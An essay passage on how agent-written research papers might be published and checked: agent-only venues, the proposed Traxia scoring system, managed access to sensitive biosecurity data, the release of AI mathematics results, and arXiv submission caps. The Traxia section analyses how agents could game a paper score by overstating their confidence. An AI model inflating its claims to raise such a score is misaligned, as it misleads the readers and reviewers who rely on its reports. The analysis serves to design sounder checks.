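Sending agent-written papers to separate venues would also reduce the load on human reviewers. A few such venues have operated. Agents4Science, a one-day online conference organized from Stanford University in October 2025, required every paper to have an AI system as its first author and used AI reviewers before human experts looked at the best submissions. The journal that agents founded during the experiment with 936 AI scientists also handled real submissions, but it was part of a research project, and outsiders could not publish in it.

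More ambitious plans are mostly still proposals. *Traxia* (Dogah, 2026) proposes a permanent publishing system in which agents have their own identities, publish papers, review one another and build reputations. Each paper would list its claims, with a confidence range for each, and include the reasoning that led to them. The agent would digitally sign the record so that later changes could be detected. Researchers could vouch for a paper, but would lose reputation if its reasoning turned out to be padding.

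Traxia would also give each paper a score between 0 and 1:

score = 0.4 × average confidence in the claims + 0.35 × replication score + 0.25 × share of claims with complete reasoning

The replication score starts at 0.5 and changes as others try to repeat the work. Suppose an agent is 60% confident in its claims, supplies complete reasoning for all of them, and nobody has yet tried to replicate them. Its paper scores 0.24 for confidence, 0.25 for reasoning and 0.175 for replication, or about 0.67 in total. If the agent overstates its confidence as 90%, the score rises by 0.12, about two thirds of the 0.175 it would gain from a successful replication. Agents readily overclaim, so inflating confidence looks like an easier way to game the score than padding the reasoning, which Dogah considers the main way.

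None of this has had a real test. As of June 2026, Traxia had a partial prototype of the paper format, the agent identities and the score. The peer-review system was in development, and the system for staking reputation was only a design. A venue like this could reduce the load on human reviewers, but anyone using its papers would still need to know how often its agents approve wrong results.

### Holding back correct results

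These rules all deal with papers that may be wrong, thin or badly understood. When a correct result could help someone cause harm, its authors have options besides publishing everything or nothing. Staged release gives the result to a few people first and to everyone later. Under managed access, a custodian keeps the sensitive parts and decides who may see them.

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check orders for dangerous sequences. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), a team led from Microsoft, reported in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* that AI design tools could produce sequences the software missed. Before publishing the study in *Science*, they told the software's makers and worked with them on improvements.

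The published paper leaves out the most sensitive data and code. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a nonprofit, holds this material, which the team sorted into tiers by how much harm it could do. Researchers who want access must give their name, employer and intended use. Biosecurity experts review each request, and researchers who get access sign an agreement about how they will use the material.

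This arrangement lets qualified outsiders check the work, which a secret report would not. It is also better for science than redactions that no outside researcher can ask to see, such as those in METR's study of Anthropic. But it slows checking, and a scientist at an unknown institution may find it harder to get approval than one at a famous university. We also can't easily tell how much harm it prevents. The delay before publication probably helped most here, because it gave the software's makers time to fix a specific weakness. A delay is less useful when no fix exists.

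Agents complicate managed access because custodians wrote their rules for people. If an approved researcher gives restricted data to an agent, the data may end up in the agent's logs or on another company's servers. Google DeepMind recommends that funders develop secure ways for agents to work with sensitive data in fields such as genomics and virology, with auditing built in. It suggests learning from OpenSAFELY, a system that gives human researchers secure access to health data. Google DeepMind does not describe a working version for agents.

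### Releasing mathematics by committee

In mathematics, the harm from a sudden release falls mainly on other mathematicians. Gusev and Bernal Neira recount the events around OpenAI's announcement of a Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working toward the same result for about a year, and had posted proofs for two related systems of equations the day before. Buckmaster says OpenAI began its run after hearing of their progress. OpenAI says it investigated and ruled out any influence from his prompts to its coding agent. Three days after the announcement, more than two dozen holders of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, signed a declaration that AI companies' push to use mathematical problems as a benchmark was damaging the field.

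OpenAI then announced an independent group of mathematicians, hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, to advise it on how to assess and communicate new results. The company also said that the same model had resolved more than 100 further open problems, and that the group would help coordinate their release.

Gusev and Bernal Neira, by contrast, published all of their agents' work unedited, as it stood on September 25, and said they had not checked most of it. They agree that rushed announcements can come before results are understood and properly credited. But they doubt that anyone can control the pace for long, because anybody with access to current models can produce such results.

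Both approaches have drawbacks. While OpenAI withholds a proof, a doctoral student may spend a year on a problem the company has already solved. Announcing which problems are solved, without the proofs, would spare her that, but nobody could check the announcement. Immediate release avoids the wasted year but leaves the checking to readers, and one who skips the warning may build on a mistake. Coordination is most useful when a result is important enough for people to compete over the credit, and makes less sense for the routine results that make up most of Gusev and Bernal Neira's collection.

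A committee may also struggle with the number of papers. OpenAI's October release presented the field with 722 mathematics papers within a month, whatever part the advisory group played in it. Buckmaster and Alpöge used a simpler safeguard that needs no committee when they held back a third result because they had not finished verifying it.

### Limit the volume or label everything?

Submission limits are meant to protect the time of moderators, who are mostly unpaid. A paper now takes less work to produce than before but as much work to moderate, so without a limit a few prolific authors can take up most of the moderators' time. A cap also gives authors a reason to submit only their best work. Because it doesn't depend on detecting AI, it can't lead to false accusations of AI use.

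Avasthi argues that the cap penalizes honest researchers for the behavior of a few. A laboratory that finishes three papers after two years of work has to wait, while a paper mill, a business that sells fake or worthless papers, can get around the cap by rotating its submitters. She also objects to treating narrow papers as a problem, because a failed experiment or a single figure with its data can save another laboratory months, and AI will help honest scientists produce many more of these. She proposes that servers sort submissions by their evidence. Papers linked to data, code and a record of what the AI did would go through quickly, and the others would wait for a closer look. Machines could check whether the statistics follow from the data.

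This is close to Gusev and Bernal Neira's proposal to publish every result with its verification status, and the two have the same weak point. Avasthi expects records to be easy for honest authors to keep and hard to fake. But without faking anything, an agent can run a trivial experiment, keep perfect records and write a worthless paper about it. Good records would show that the work took place, but somebody would still have to decide whether the paper was worth reading.

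Some of this disagreement is about facts that arXiv could establish. Suppose 1,000 people would each have sent six papers in a month. The cap stops four from each of them, or 4,000 papers, about a tenth of September's total. If 90% of those papers are poor, the cap spares moderators 3,600 bad papers and delays 400 good ones. If only 30% are poor, it spares them 1,200 bad papers and delays 2,800 good ones. arXiv could estimate the share from its records before October by checking how often moderators rejected the third and later papers from one person in a month. A high rejection rate would favor the cap if waits for everyone else also became shorter after the cap began.

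To test labels, experts could audit random samples of papers with each label and see whether those marked as machine-checked or reviewed by agents contain fewer errors than unchecked ones. Someone would also have to test whether readers take the labels into account, since a label does little good if people cite an unchecked claim as readily as a proved one. To test automated sorting, a server could run it alongside its moderators for a few months and count the good papers it would have held up. Researchers could also have agents produce convincing records for worthless studies and see how many get through.

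A server could also separate posting a result from asking people to review it. Gusev and Bernal Neira's collection takes up no moderator's time, because nobody has to read it before it appears. A server could likewise post any number of labeled results without anyone reading them first, and limit only how many each author may send to human reviewers. It would still have to screen for the rare result that could do serious harm, because after posting it would be too late for managed access.
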